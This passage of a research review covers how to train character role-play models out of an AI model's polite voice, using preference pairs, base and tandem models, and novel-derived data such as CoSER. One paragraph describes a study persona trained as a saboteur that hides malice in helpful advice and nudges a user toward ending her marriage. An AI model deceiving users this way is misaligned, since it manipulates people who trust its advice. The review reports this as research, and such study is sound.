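This approach should preserve a butler's courtesy better than deletion does. If the butler is courteous both with and without his profile, training on the pair does little to discourage courtesy. This also limits how well the method works for villains. A role prompt moves a model only part of the way from its default, so some of the assistant's manner will appear in both replies, and the pair can't teach the model to avoid what they have in common.

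The results on CharacterEval, a Chinese benchmark, show this weakness or a similar one. A trained scoring model rated the replies out of 5. Each cell gives the score with an ordinary role prompt, then the score after the full method.

| Measure | Baichuan2-7B | Qwen-7B | CharacterGLM-6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 3.618 → 3.502 | 3.036 → 2.756 | 2.318 → 2.246 |
| The character's habitual expressions | 3.081 → 3.018 | 2.780 → 2.641 | 2.075 → 2.138 |
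| Communication skills | 2.710 → 3.099 | 2.791 → 3.186 | 1.652 → 1.805 |
| Empathy | 2.964 → 3.171 | 2.838 → 3.068 | 2.129 → 2.458 |

Human-likeness scores, which are lower for robotic and emotionless replies, fell for all three models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered them by about as much, so the preference pairs were probably not the cause. Scores for empathy and communication skills rose. Both count as improvements on the benchmark because they make a character warmer and more likable, but those traits don't suit a merciless moneylender. A developer who relied on the overall score could train a model against the default voice and still end up with one that plays villains more gently.

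Ten researchers and interns from the company behind the method compared 500 pairs of replies for each of two models and preferred the trained versions overall. After training, Qwen-7B won 303 comparisons and lost 60, and Baichuan2-7B won 262 and lost 195. The raters judged conversational ability, fit with the profile and appeal, so their votes don't show whether the replies sounded less like an assistant.

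The small models first needed 1,000 examples from a GPT model to learn the question-and-answer format, and these could add contamination. In the published example, a crime boss tells Chen Jinmo, a fishmonger and assassin, that a man called Li Hongwei has woken up. Chen asks about Li's condition and then says, "What is the relationship between us?" This sounds more like an assistant asking a user to clarify, though an assassin might also ask it to get information. Ji and colleagues found that Qwen scored only slightly lower when it wrote its own examples, at 58.38 out of 100 instead of 58.82.

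### A second model for the better reply

In Maiya and colleagues' training pairs, GLM 4.5 Air writes the preferred reply after reading about ten first-person statements describing the desired character, and the student model writes the rejected reply without them. The rejected reply is therefore in the student's ordinary assistant voice. But because the preferred reply comes from another aligned model, training can also pass on any habits that GLM has and the student lacks.

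Their personas are versions of an AI assistant, not fictional characters, but one of them shows that a therapist's register can survive this kind of training. The "misaligned" persona is a saboteur who hides malice in helpful advice. When a user says she has had enough of her husband, the trained Llama model replies, "It sounds like you're feeling trapped in something that no longer serves you", and then nudges her towards ending the marriage. The register suits this persona, but a pirate trained the same way could keep it too, if GLM used it in the better replies.

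Human writing would avoid this problem. Data sets such as Gutenberg DPO pair human prose with model prose, and a developer can treat the human version as the better one. But the two versions differ in much more than the assistant's voice. If the human prose comes from old novels, a model may learn long sentences and old-fashioned vocabulary along with the conflict. A model would learn the right lesson more easily from pairs that give a human line and a generated line for the same moment in a scene.

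### Villains who overshoot

Pushing a model away from politeness can turn a character into a caricature. The DPO loss never reaches zero, so training always favours a wider gap between the preferred and rejected replies. If every rejected line is too soft, the data has no examples of excessive harshness, and the moneylender may start threatening people who ask him the time. Adding some needlessly cruel rejected lines would discourage this too, though none of these studies tried it.

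Rewriting can also exaggerate a character's voice. Zhu asked GLM-4.7 to restate a plain sentence about training at the weekend in the voice of Zhongli, a solemn character from the game *Genshin Impact*. The model added references to alchemy and a contract with his homeland. The prompt partly caused this, because it told the model to use a list of Zhongli's typical words. The full method changed the sentence less, having Zhongli say that he was merely training, nothing more.

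Maiya and colleagues found exaggeration to be a bigger problem with steering. When they steered a Llama model to be sarcastic, it produced a rant in capital letters. Responses from their full training were judged more coherent than those from steering in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons. They also beat responses from training on the preference pairs alone in 75 to 88 per cent, so the pairs may need a further training stage to produce natural speech. The judge was GLM 4.5 Air, which had also written the better replies in the pairs.

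### What a false alarm does

The treatments also differ in how they affect clean lines that the detector flags by mistake. In the last section's example, more than half of the flagged lines were clean.

| Treatment | Work for each flagged line | Effect on a clean line flagged by mistake | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude it from the loss | None | The model doesn't learn to write it | The model sees fewer concessions |
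| Rewrite it | One rewrite and a check | Its style changes, perhaps for the worse | None, if the meaning stays the same |
| Use it as a negative example | One better reply, then a second stage of training | The model learns to avoid it | The model can learn to refuse |

With that detector, most of the negative examples would teach the model to avoid lines that were in character. If a second, independent check also had to flag each line, few of them would. So it makes sense to flag lines liberally when excluding them from the loss, but to use a line as a negative example only after a stricter check.

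Changing what a character does can also affect the rest of the scene. If an editor replaces a concession ("Fine. A month") with a threat ("Thursday. Or I take the boat"), the fisherman's thanks in the next line no longer make sense, and everything after it may need rewriting. A preference pair needs only the dialogue up to that point and two possible replies, so the developer can correct the concession without rewriting the later lines.

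## Do base or lightly tuned models write character dialogue without these habits?

Deletion, rewriting and preference training all deal with dialogue that an aligned model has already written. A developer could avoid some of that work by generating the dialogue with a model that was never trained as an assistant. Base models write in a wider range of voices than their aligned versions, and several studies find their style closer to human writing, but they are hard to direct. The best evidence on dialogue comes from models that imitate chatbot users, so it applies only indirectly to fictional characters.

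### Many speakers in one model

The argument for base models is that they have read an enormous number of speakers and that nobody has trained them to be one in particular. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, write this as a mixture. If $c$ is the text so far and $u$ is the next utterance, then

$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz$$

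Here $z$ is everything about the speaker that the text doesn't state, such as personality, mood and goals. Sampling from this formula amounts to picking a likely speaker and then a likely line for that speaker.

Suppose a scene in which a fisherman begs a moneylender for another month implies that the lender is a hard man with probability 0.8 and a soft one with probability 0.2. If hard lenders concede 10 per cent of the time and soft ones 60 per cent, the next line is a concession 20 per cent of the time. If an added page shows that the lender has already taken somebody's boat, the probability that he is hard might rise to 0.98, and concessions would fall to 11 per cent. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training largely breaks this link between context and dialogue, because developers want one consistent voice whatever the context. This overstates the effect in role-play, where a role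 prompt still moves an aligned model part of the way towards the character. The formula is also idealised, since it assumes that the training text represents people fairly and that the model has learned it perfectly.

Base models do seem to have what they need to produce unpleasant characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for activation directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) in successive versions of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining. Directions from the base model could still steer the finished assistant, but each stage of post-training changed how well they worked. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the impolite direction, which the paper links to the polite register of the example replies. The evil and sycophantic directions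 weakened only in the next stage, DPO.

A lightly tuned model, with supervised fine-tuning but no preference training, might therefore be too polite to write a rude character well but still able to write a wicked one. This is an inference, because the experiment measured how strongly a model responded to steering and not what it wrote without steering.

### A page to continue

A base model won't reliably follow an instruction to play a moneylender, so the developer gives it a text in which a moneylender is already speaking. The prompt might describe his office, include a few of his earlier exchanges and stop just after his name, so that the most likely continuation is his next line. Moskvoretskii and colleagues prompted their base models similarly, turning the usual system prompt into a third-person description ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm") and the user's question into a situation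 in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet.

In a base model's prompt, sample dialogue matters more than a description of the character. Kang and colleagues report that short samples of a person's own dialogue can keep a base model writing as that person. A brief list of traits leaves most details about the person unspecified, so the moneylender's wife might be dead in one run and alive in another from the same profile. The paper recommends adding each newly invented fact to the prompt before generating more. The samples also need to be free of assistant habits, because a base model given dialogue written by GPT-4o will most likely continue in GPT-4o's style.

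The main drawback of base models is that they are hard to control. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of style, excludes them because they tend not to follow instructions. Kang and colleagues, who favour base models, acknowledge that these models sometimes go off topic and can lose track of what a speaker wants over a long conversation. Forgetting that he wants his money would spoil a merciless lender as much as being too kind to ask for it.

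Light fine-tuning doesn't remove these faults. UserLM-8b, a Llama 3 base model fine-tuned to write the user's side of a chat, needed four filters to run in full conversations. The filters stopped it from opening messages with "I", "You" or "Here", which it did constantly, and from ending the chat. They also removed messages of fewer than three or more than 25 words, and any that repeated an earlier message or the prompt word for word. A developer could use similar filters on a character's lines, although a ban on opening with "I" would also block some good ones, such as a moneylender's threats.

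### Coffee as a soothing friend

Studies of creative writing offer some of the clearest comparisons between base and aligned models. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), the 70B version of Llama 3.1 and two aligned versions of it wrote four-line poems. For each of four topics, people compared 15 poems, five from each model. On every topic, they judged a base-model poem the most original and an aligned-model poem the most pleasant. The base model's winning poem about coffee described adenosine and receptors, while a poem from one of the aligned models called coffee "a soothing friend".

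People's overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (average rank correlation 0.34) but not with originality (-0.08). This fits the suggestion that human raters helped create the assistant's manner. It also means that choosing a generator by popularity could rule out the base model, whose poems had a median rank of only 10.5 out of 15 for preference. However, each contest was for the single best poem, which favours a model with erratic output. A developer who can generate many lines and keep a few would also benefit from erratic output, but only with a reliable way to find the good lines.

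Longer prose shows a similar difference. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how predictable stories are, word by word, and found base models closest to human writers. The gap was wider for aligned versions in 18 to 20 of 22 comparisons, depending on the measure. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Brown and colleagues, 2024) found that aligned models differ more from humans in grammar and rhetoric than base models do. In the notes *llm style*, Reinhart adds that GPT-4o and Llama 3 tend to write in a dense, academic style even when the prompt comes from fiction or a television script. That style resembles the assistant's habit of giving explanations nobody requested.

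*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) reports that the base version of Llama 3.1 matched human style best overall in English. An older base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, also did very well, which the researchers suggest is partly because it was the last model they tested to be trained without text from earlier language models. Newer base models have been trained on web pages that contain assistants' answers, so they may have picked up some of the assistant voice even before alignment. Llama 3.1's strong result suggests that this was not yet a serious problem in 2024, but it is weak evidence about a base model released in 2026. The advantage of base models may also be smaller in other languages, since *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) reports that models matched human style less well in Czech than in English.

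These studies measured models' writing, not training data or character models. They also didn't count how often a character hedges, reassures someone or gives in, and a base model could write varied, human-sounding prose in which every lender still grants the extra month.

### Trained on real users

UserLM comes closer to a test of dialogue. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models to write the human messages in 343,951 WildChat conversations between people and ChatGPT. Each model received the conversation so far and a general statement of what the user wanted. The researchers trained two 8B models on the same human messages, one starting from the base version of Llama 3 and the other from the aligned version.

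| Test of the 8B model | Started from aligned version | Started from base version | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in opening messages | 89.0 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Words copied from the stated goal | 8.9% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Detector's estimate that a person wrote it | 56.5% | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Stayed in the user's role | 95.5% | 94.0% | Not measured |
| Kept to the user's goal | 97.8% | 94.7% | Not measured |

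The third row is the most relevant to the assistant's register because, as Naous and colleagues point out, such detectors mainly recognise text in an assistant's style. The model that started from the base version sounded much more like a person. GPT-4o scored only 3.3 per cent when prompted to play a user, even though the prompt asked for short messages and occasional typos.

The last two rows test how the simulator behaves when it plays the user. In one test, it asks a multiple-choice question, and the chatbot says it isn't sure and asks for the answer. The simulator fails if it answers, because it is then acting as the assistant. In the other, the chatbot proposes a different topic, and the simulator has to insist on its own. GPT-4o passed the first test 38.9 per cent of the time and the second 71.0 per cent. Both fine-tuned models passed more than 93 per cent of the time, and the one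 that started from the aligned version did slightly better.

So the starting point affected how the model sounded, but training on people who wanted something was the main reason it didn't give way. If the same holds for fiction, starting from a base model would help remove the moneylender's customer-service phrases. Whether he grants the month would depend more on what moneylenders do in the training data.

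Merely prompting the base model was much less successful. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which for a text of $N$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

A perplexity of 4 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The figures are for real users' messages when the model is given the user's general goal. PRISM is a second collection of chats that was not used in training.

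| 8B model | WildChat | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, base version | 48.13 | 40.86 |
| Llama 3, aligned version | 21.40 | 36.29 |
| UserLM-8b | 4.33 | 7.42 |

This base model predicted people's messages worse than an assistant did on both collections, although its training on writing by so many people should have made it better. On WildChat, it even did worse than a 1B base model, which scored 29.09. The format is a likely reason. Aligned models have been trained on a lot of chat markup and many requests to a chatbot, while an untuned model has to infer from the prompt what kind of text it is predicting.

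Kang and colleagues got a better result by giving base models the dialogue in its natural format. They compared seven base models with their aligned versions. The base models predicted human replies about as well as their own, while the aligned models predicted human replies much less well than their own. On a scale where 1 means model-written and human messages are statistically indistinguishable, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three collections, and aligned models scored substantially lower. For character dialogue, this favours prompting with a script or a page of a novel over a chat template.

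### An aligned model that learned to sound human

The next version of UserLM complicates the case for base models, because it began as an assistant. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, started from the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on human messages and then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \times (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}})$$

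The quality term is 0 if the model copies its instructions, repeats itself or switches to the assistant's role partway through, and 1 otherwise. The other terms reward it for communicating the whole goal, sounding human and stopping at the right time. A small classifier trained to tell real users from simulated ones scores how human it sounds.

The researchers counted a simulated conversation as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80 per cent of the goal and fooled at least one of three detectors.

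| Simulated user | Starting point | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with a prompt | Aligned | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a prompt | Aligned | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| UserLM-8b | Base | 50.2% | 13.0% |
| UserLM-2.0 before reinforcement learning | Aligned | 68.2% | 27.8% |
| UserLM-2.0 | Aligned | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | | 100% | 80.2% |

After fine-tuning on human messages, the same aligned Llama model fooled a detector 68.2 per cent of the time, up from 2.6 per cent. An aligned model can therefore still learn to write more like a person, at least in short messages to a chatbot. The comparison with UserLM-8b doesn't settle whether it is better to start from a base model or an aligned one, because Gul and colleagues used newer data and removed conversations with only one user message. They also didn't include a version of UserLM-2.0 that started from a base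 model.

The table also makes the final model look slightly better than it is. Detectors trained specifically to recognise each simulator gave UserLM-2.0's conversations an average probability of 9.4 per cent of being real, down from 25.3 per cent before reinforcement learning. The model had become better at its task but easier for a specially trained detector to recognise.

One of their side experiments is relevant to training the assistant's voice out of a character. The researchers replaced the classifier with an LLM judge that scored how human the messages sounded. The resulting model fooled a detector in only 14.0 per cent of conversations, or 24.5 per cent when the judge compared simulated and real conversations directly. Both did worse than a model trained with no naturalness reward, which fooled the detector in 42.0 per cent. A fixed classifier did no better than the judges, so the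 researchers retrained theirs every 25 steps.

### Letting the assistant choose but not write

A tandem model divides the work between a base model and an aligned one. In Kang and colleagues' version, the base model writes several candidate replies $u$ to the context $c$, and the aligned model gives each a score $s$. The reply that goes into the dialogue is

$$\hat{u} = \arg\max_{u \,\in\, \{u^{(1)},\dots,u^{(N)}\}} s(u, c)$$

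The aligned model can choose or reject candidate replies but can't edit them, so its own phrasing never enters the dialogue. Its ability to follow the context still helps it discard replies that make no sense.

The tandem model wrote messages nearly as close to human ones as the base models did. It also did better than either kind of model alone at reproducing the order in which people do things in a conversation, such as asking for information and then adding a condition. On a measure that compares sequences of three such acts in restaurant and travel bookings, where 0 is a perfect match, the tandem model scored 0.280, the base models 0.325 to 0.331, and the aligned models 0.321 to 0.389.

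The most useful example for fiction involves holding something back. A person planning a trip has a private list of preferences, including outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opens by asking how they are, the real person says they are alright, and the base model says, "I am doing great. Thanks." The aligned model says it's good, then immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Across the test, aligned models expressed between 2.8 and 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. Part of the difference comes from aligned models repeating the wording of their instructions, which made their preferences easier to spot. Still, a model that reveals preferences this readily is badly suited to writing Maeve, whose scene depends on what she doesn't say.

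The choice of reply can bring the assistant's conduct back, though. Suppose the base model's moneylender concedes in only 10 per cent of candidates, and the aligned model always picks a concession if there is one. With eight independent candidates, he will concede

$$1 - 0.9^{8} \approx 57\%$$

of the time. The same arithmetic can help a developer who gives the selector the right instructions. If the lender refuses in just 30 per cent of candidates, at least one of the eight will be a refusal 94 per cent of the time. The selector needs his profile and a specific question, such as whether he gives anything away for nothing. Kang and colleagues tested ordinary conversations, where there was no villain for the selector to soften.

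*CreativeInstruct* (2026) mixes the two kinds of model more closely. It generates training text by switching between a base and an aligned model, so that the base model writes the creative passages. A single model trained on this text wrote more varied stories with little loss of quality, and human raters preferred it for creativity. This is one of the few results here from a model trained on such data, but the text was narrative and the researchers measured variety, not assistant voice.

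### A company with a cast of writers

MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the role-play apps Talkie and Xingye, generates training dialogue with several lightly specialised models instead of one. *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes how the company made the data for its character model, MiniMax-M2-her. MiniMax keeps a pool of expert models, each fine-tuned on text in a distinct style. The pipeline picks two for each dialogue, one for the character and one for the user, so a wordy, literary user might meet a curt, casual character.

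A planning module inserts instructions for the scene's direction and emotional tone. The experts write several candidates for each turn, and a reward model selects the best. At regular intervals, an LLM judge rewrites the latest stretch of dialogue to correct contradictions, sharpen the plot and keep the characters consistent. The rewritten text becomes the context for the next turns. A separate planner checks for scenes without conflict and can introduce an event from a character's past.

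MiniMax presents all this as a way to improve quality and diversity, not to remove an assistant's voice, though some of it should help with that too. Different writers are less likely to make every character equally courteous, and a planner that detects missing conflict could catch a scene in which everybody agrees. But the judge makes the final edit to every stretch. If the judge is an ordinary aligned model, that one model edits all the distinct voices, and each rewrite influences what the experts write next. The tandem model avoids this because its design does not let the aligned model edit. MiniMax doesn't say whether its experts began as base or aligned models, or how much of their dialogue the judge changes.

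The company's definition of a failure is sound. Its example is a tsundere, a stock figure from Japanese fiction who hides affection behind hostility. If asked whether she likes someone, she could give many good answers, but "Yes, I really like you" is plainly wrong. MiniMax-M2-her ranked first overall and fifth for its stories on the company's own benchmark, which tests for such errors in 100-turn conversations. The benchmark combines character breaks with repetition, confused pronouns and other faults, so there is no separate score for overly agreeable characters. There is also no comparison with a model trained on dialogue from a single generator, so the ranking can't be credited to the pool of experts.

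### What the polite model was for

Base models lack the assistant's manner and its safeguards for the same reason. Naous and colleagues warn that UserLM-8b may produce more toxic language than an aligned model, and that existing detectors have trouble telling its messages from a person's. West and Potts say their results are not an argument for releasing large, untested base models to the public. Some researchers draft hostile stories with models modified not to refuse, then edit them by hand, but a model that never refuses can still hedge and give in.

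The risk depends on where the developer uses the base model. If the model only generates training data, players never interact with it, and the developer can check every line before training. Kang and colleagues defend base models in research on similar grounds, and add that the aligned half of a tandem model can filter out harmful content. Without the character's profile, that filter might also remove the moneylender's threats. A base model is also unlikely to write scenes in which a player asks for a pause and gets one, so a person or an aligned model would have to write those.

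A base model is riskier as the starting point for a character model, because players talk to the result and a base model has no training in refusing dangerous requests or responding to distress. UserLM-2.0 suggests a compromise, which is to start from an aligned model and use clean dialogue to change its manner. Fine-tuning can weaken safety training too, so the developer would have to test the finished model either way. Gul and colleagues also note that a model trained on real people's messages may repeat private information.

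Alignment removes some of a model's unpredictability, a trait particularly useful for playing a scheming villain. West and Potts also had models play hide and seek against an opponent that knew the probability of each hiding place. The 70B base model escaped 75.5 per cent of the time, while Meta's aligned version escaped only 31.0 per cent of the time because its choices were easier to predict. The researchers note that this loss may be good for safety, since unpredictability helps most in competitive and possibly deceptive settings.

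## Does data drawn from human-written fiction avoid the problem?

Human-written fiction avoids part of the problem. Novelists have written many characters who refuse, lie and threaten, so a developer can collect their dialogue instead of having a model invent it. But in the largest published attempt, a language model turned the novels into training examples, and the training started from an aligned model and included general assistant data. One of the resulting character models can still lapse into reassurance.

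### From novels to training examples

For CoSER, Wang and colleagues obtained the text of 771 of the top 1,000 titles on Goodreads' "Best Books Ever" list, from *Pride and Prejudice* to *The Hunger Games*. The data set covers 17,966 characters and has 29,798 conversations with a total of 392,298 utterances, or about 13 per conversation.

The pipeline first cuts each book into pieces, mostly at chapter headings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then finds the important episodes in each piece, carrying any unfinished episode over to the next piece. For each episode, it writes a summary, describes the setting and what each character wants, and lists the conversation line by line. It puts thoughts in square brackets and actions in parentheses, and assigns weather and crowds to a speaker called Environment. In a separate request, it expands the setting and motives without revealing what follows. It then matches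 different names for the same person and writes a profile of each character.

Every character in a conversation provides a separate training example. The model reads everyone's lines, but the loss covers only that character's. A novel with the moneylender scene would therefore yield one example that trains the model on his refusal and another that trains it on the fisherman's plea, with no simulated speaker on either side. Wang and colleagues also randomly varied the wording of the prompts, so no fixed sentence like *OpenCharacter*'s "Be helpful and harmless" accompanies every character.

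### What Claude added

Wang and colleagues say that speech always comes from the original dialogue, but their extraction prompt allows exceptions. It sets a minimum of ten utterances per conversation and instructs Claude to create dialogue that fits the plot where a book has no explicit conversation. A four-line quarrel would need six more utterances to reach the minimum, though some of these could be actions or descriptions of the surroundings. The paper doesn't report how many lines Claude invented.

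Characters' thoughts can let in more of the assistant's voice, because the prompt calls for one at the start of every utterance and novels supply few of them. When Cersei Lannister walks naked through a hostile crowd in *A Dance with Dragons*, the chapter follows her point of view, so Claude could take thoughts such as "Words are wind" from the page. In *A Storm of Swords*, the scene where Lysa Arryn threatens to throw her niece Sansa from a great height follows Sansa's point of view, so Claude had to work out Lysa's thoughts itself. It wrote, "My blood is boiling with jealousy and rage." The line is hostile enough, but Lysa explains her feelings as if somebody had asked about them. Many novels don't show the villain's thoughts, so villains' thoughts are probably model-written more often than heroes' are.

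Characters' thoughts can also come from the prompt. For models other than CoSER's own, the test prompt includes "I'm terrified, but I must appear strong" as a sample thought. Perrin and Faile both think those exact words in GPT-4o's version of the Emond's Field scene, from the same benchmark. GPT-4o probably copied the sample, so the repetition is weaker evidence of an assistant's voice than it first appears.

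Claude's profiles may soften characters, as *RoleLLM*'s profile of Sherlock Holmes did. The prompt has Claude describe a character's development throughout the story and lets it use prior knowledge of the book. A profile of Ebenezer Scrooge would therefore mention his eventual generosity, which would be in the model's context when it plays the miser of the opening pages.

CoSER's training adds assistant influence in two other ways. Its 8B and 70B models started from the aligned versions of Llama 3.1, and their training mixed about 100 million tokens of role-play with an equal amount from Tulu 3, a collection of general instruction data. Wang and colleagues added Tulu 3 to preserve the models' general abilities. They don't report a version trained without it, or one that started from a base model.

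### Better scores and shorter answers

The models were better at acting after training than before. The table shows Wang and colleagues' results on scenes held out from training. GPT-4o assigned the scores in the first two columns, on a scale with a maximum of around 100. The anthropomorphism score covers assistant-like behaviour, and BLEU measures wording shared with the novel.

| Model | Average of four aspects | Anthropomorphism | BLEU | Human score out of 10 |
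|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSER 70B | 59.06 | 53.33 | 10.10 | 6.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 55.49 | 45.95 | 4.82 | Not rated |
| CoSER 8B | 56.45 | 47.23 | 9.40 | 4.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 52.99 | 45.36 | 4.59 | 3.60 |
| GPT-4o | 59.95 | 48.93 | 5.90 | 4.97 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.22 | 48.50 | 5.17 | 6.20 |

The 70B model scored 7.4 points higher on anthropomorphism than its starting model and had the highest score of any model tested. The 8B model gained only 1.9 points, about as much as the starting model's score varied between runs. The human raters preferred CoSER 70B to GPT-4o and Claude, but they could see the original conversation, which favours a model that has learned to write like the novels.

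When Wang and colleagues gave CoSER's models a personality test, the models tended to answer briefly or not at all, so the researchers had to add a request for honest and detailed responses. This is the clearest sign of a change in conduct, since an assistant would hardly need such a request, while a character might quite plausibly not care to discuss his personality with a stranger. But the researchers give no figures for how often this happened.

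The scene of Cersei's walk shows a similar difference. In the novel, her only spoken words in the extracted passage are "Yes, septa." CoSER 70B's Cersei says nothing aloud and keeps her anger in her thoughts. GPT-4o's Cersei delivers maxims about humility and power, while Claude's threatens revenge in nearly every speech. As with Claude's Maeve, open hostility replaces control. CoSER 70B also makes an odd mistake. One of the women shaming Cersei thinks, "I must support the queen", and then starts chanting "Shame". Her kindly motive could be a trace of the assistant's voice, or just an error about who is on whose side.

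Claude's invented thoughts seem to have helped more than they hurt. A 70B model trained without thoughts scored 49.93 for anthropomorphism, compared with 53.33 for the full version. The judge saw only speech and actions, so the thoughts must have improved what the characters said and did. A thought may help by giving a character an aim before he speaks. When the researchers also left thoughts out of the test, the advantage shrank to 2.5 points for the 70B model and disappeared for the 8B model.

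Human writing can help even if the model isn't trained on it. When the first three messages came from the novel and the model wrote the rest, GPT-4o's score for anthropomorphism rose from 48.93 to 58.51 and CoSER 70B's rose from 53.33 to 59.24, nearly closing the gap between them. Some of the increase may come from the models having fewer messages to get wrong, but a developer with a small collection of human scenes could use their openings to set the right voice for a generator.

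### The same scenes by two writers

A small experiment in the appendix of Wang and colleagues' paper comes closest to isolating the effect of human-written dialogue. They fine-tuned the aligned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 scenes, using either the novels' dialogue or GPT-4o's version of the same scenes. On 100 new scenes, the model trained on the novels' dialogue scored 55.3 and the one trained on GPT-4o's scored 54.7.

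Wang and colleagues count this as a win for authentic dialogue, but CoSER 8B's average varied by about 0.6 points between runs, as much as the difference they report. The data sets differed much more than the models trained on them. DeepSeek-R1, judging without the original for comparison, gave the novels' dialogue 85.1 and GPT-4o's 76.2. It may have recognised some of the famous scenes, which would inflate the novels' score.

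The student was trained on only 200 scenes and started from an aligned model, so it may not have changed much in either case. The single average score could also hide opposite changes, such as less courtesy but a weaker plot. Human dialogue may still be cleaner, but the experiment gives little reason to expect a large gain from a small amount of it.

Their other comparison is less informative. Higgs-Llama-3-70B, which its developers fine-tuned on synthetic dialogue, scored 54.74, slightly below the aligned Llama 3.1 70B at 55.49. The Higgs model's name indicates that it belongs to the earlier Llama 3 family, so the synthetic dialogue isn't the only difference between the two models.

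### Reassurance for Michelangelo

*ACTOR* (Gao, Ju and colleagues, 2026) includes two scenes in which CoSER 8B drifts towards an assistant's manner despite its training on novels. In one, Michelangelo shows his friend Tommaso a wooden model of the dome of St Peter's and worries that he is losing his perspective. Tommaso tells him, "Trust in your instincts," and two turns later asks, "How can I assist you in bringing this vision to life?" The encouragement fits Tommaso's description, in which he admires Michelangelo and wants to support him, but the offer is worded much more like a chatbot's than a Renaissance nobleman's.

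In the other scene, the dying Heathcliff of *Wuthering Heights* has withdrawn from everyone and refuses to eat. In CoSER 8B's version, he tells his housekeeper, Ellen Dean, that he is better, thanks her, and asks whether she misses him. She says he has been kind to her in the past, and he thanks her again. Here his conduct is wrong as well as his register, because the scene depends on him rejecting her care.

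Gao and colleagues selected these scenes as illustrations and state that the scenes don't establish how often either pattern occurs. The scenes also don't show whether the reassurance comes from the aligned Llama model, Tulu 3, Claude's additions, or novels in which friends comfort each other. In Gao and colleagues' wider test, which used CoSER's method with GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, CoSER 8B still scored higher than the aligned Llama 3.1 8B on human-likeness, by 6.96 to 2.80. Both scores are very low, but they can't be compared with the figures in the table because the set-up differed from the original.

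### Teaching the action

Gao and colleagues' own method uses novels to teach what characters do. With the help of generative AI, they extracted decisions from 143 literary works, including spoken replies and deliberate silences. For each one, a model wrote three alternatives that would be plausible in the scene but wrong for the character. Training then treats the author's choice as the better reply $y^+$ and one alternative as the worse reply $y^-$. As in Maiya and colleagues' training, an extra term on top of DPO rewards the better reply directly:

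$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y^+|}\sum_{t}\log \pi(y^+_t \mid x, y^+_{<t})$$

$\alpha$ sets the weight of that term, and $x$ contains the character's profile, earlier behaviour and current scene. The profile changes as the story goes on, and the model receives only the version from before the decision. This deals with the Scrooge problem, because his generosity enters the profile only after he has changed.

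In the test, a model picks a character's next action from four options, with names and book titles removed. Training raised the accuracy of the aligned Qwen 2.5 7B from 71.34 to 80.20 per cent, and the trained model did almost as well on books left out of training. In one published example, a chambermaid has been teasing a man with hints about somebody's visits. The model chose "I'll tell" before training and the book's reply, "Certainly not", afterwards. In another, a man has drawn his sword to kill an enemy when somebody steps between them. Before training, the model had him protect the enemy, but afterwards it had him fight the newcomer, as he does in the book.

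These choices look like an assistant's eagerness to help and dislike of violence, but a third case doesn't fit this pattern. A man who is recognisably Scrooge, after his change of heart, pretends to be angry with his clerk for being late. The untrained model chose to punish the clerk, and the trained one chose to raise his salary. Gao and colleagues picked all three cases to show the benefits of their method. The wrong options weren't designed to sound like an assistant, so the accuracy figures measure judgement about characters in general. The trained model might partly have learned to recognise model-written options, although Gao and colleagues matched those options to the real ones in length and form.

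CoSER 8B scored 57.41 per cent on this test, compared with 69.15 per cent for the aligned Llama it started from. Practice at writing a character's lines may not help a model choose the character's actions, and fine-tuning may also have made CoSER 8B worse at multiple-choice questions. Gao and colleagues warn against reading the result as a sign of weaker role-playing overall.

### A supplier who won't lower his price

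People tend to prefer human-written role-play, though not necessarily because it sounds less like an assistant. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a scenario from a communication-training company in which the user negotiates a software contract with a supplier. At each of 23 turns, raters compared the supplier's scripted reply with one from Llama 3 8B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on 90 selected training scenarios. The checkpoint they list appears to be the base version. Each of the 38 raters judged about half of the conversation.

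Fewer than half chose the model's reply in 20 of the 23 turns. Ratings of overall quality, on a scale from 1 to 5, also moved apart as the conversation went on. The fitted difference between the model's replies and the human ones at turn $t$ is

$$0.008 - 0.029\,t$$

Lu and colleagues describe the model's quality as degrading sharply, but their coefficients suggest a milder decline. The model's replies lost only 0.002 points per turn, while the human replies gained 0.027. By the last turn, the fitted gap is about two-thirds of a point in favour of the human script. They also report no significant difference in average quality, based on a coefficient of 0.008. Unless they centred the turn numbers, that coefficient describes the gap at the start of the conversation. Halfway through, the fitted gap is already about a third of a point.

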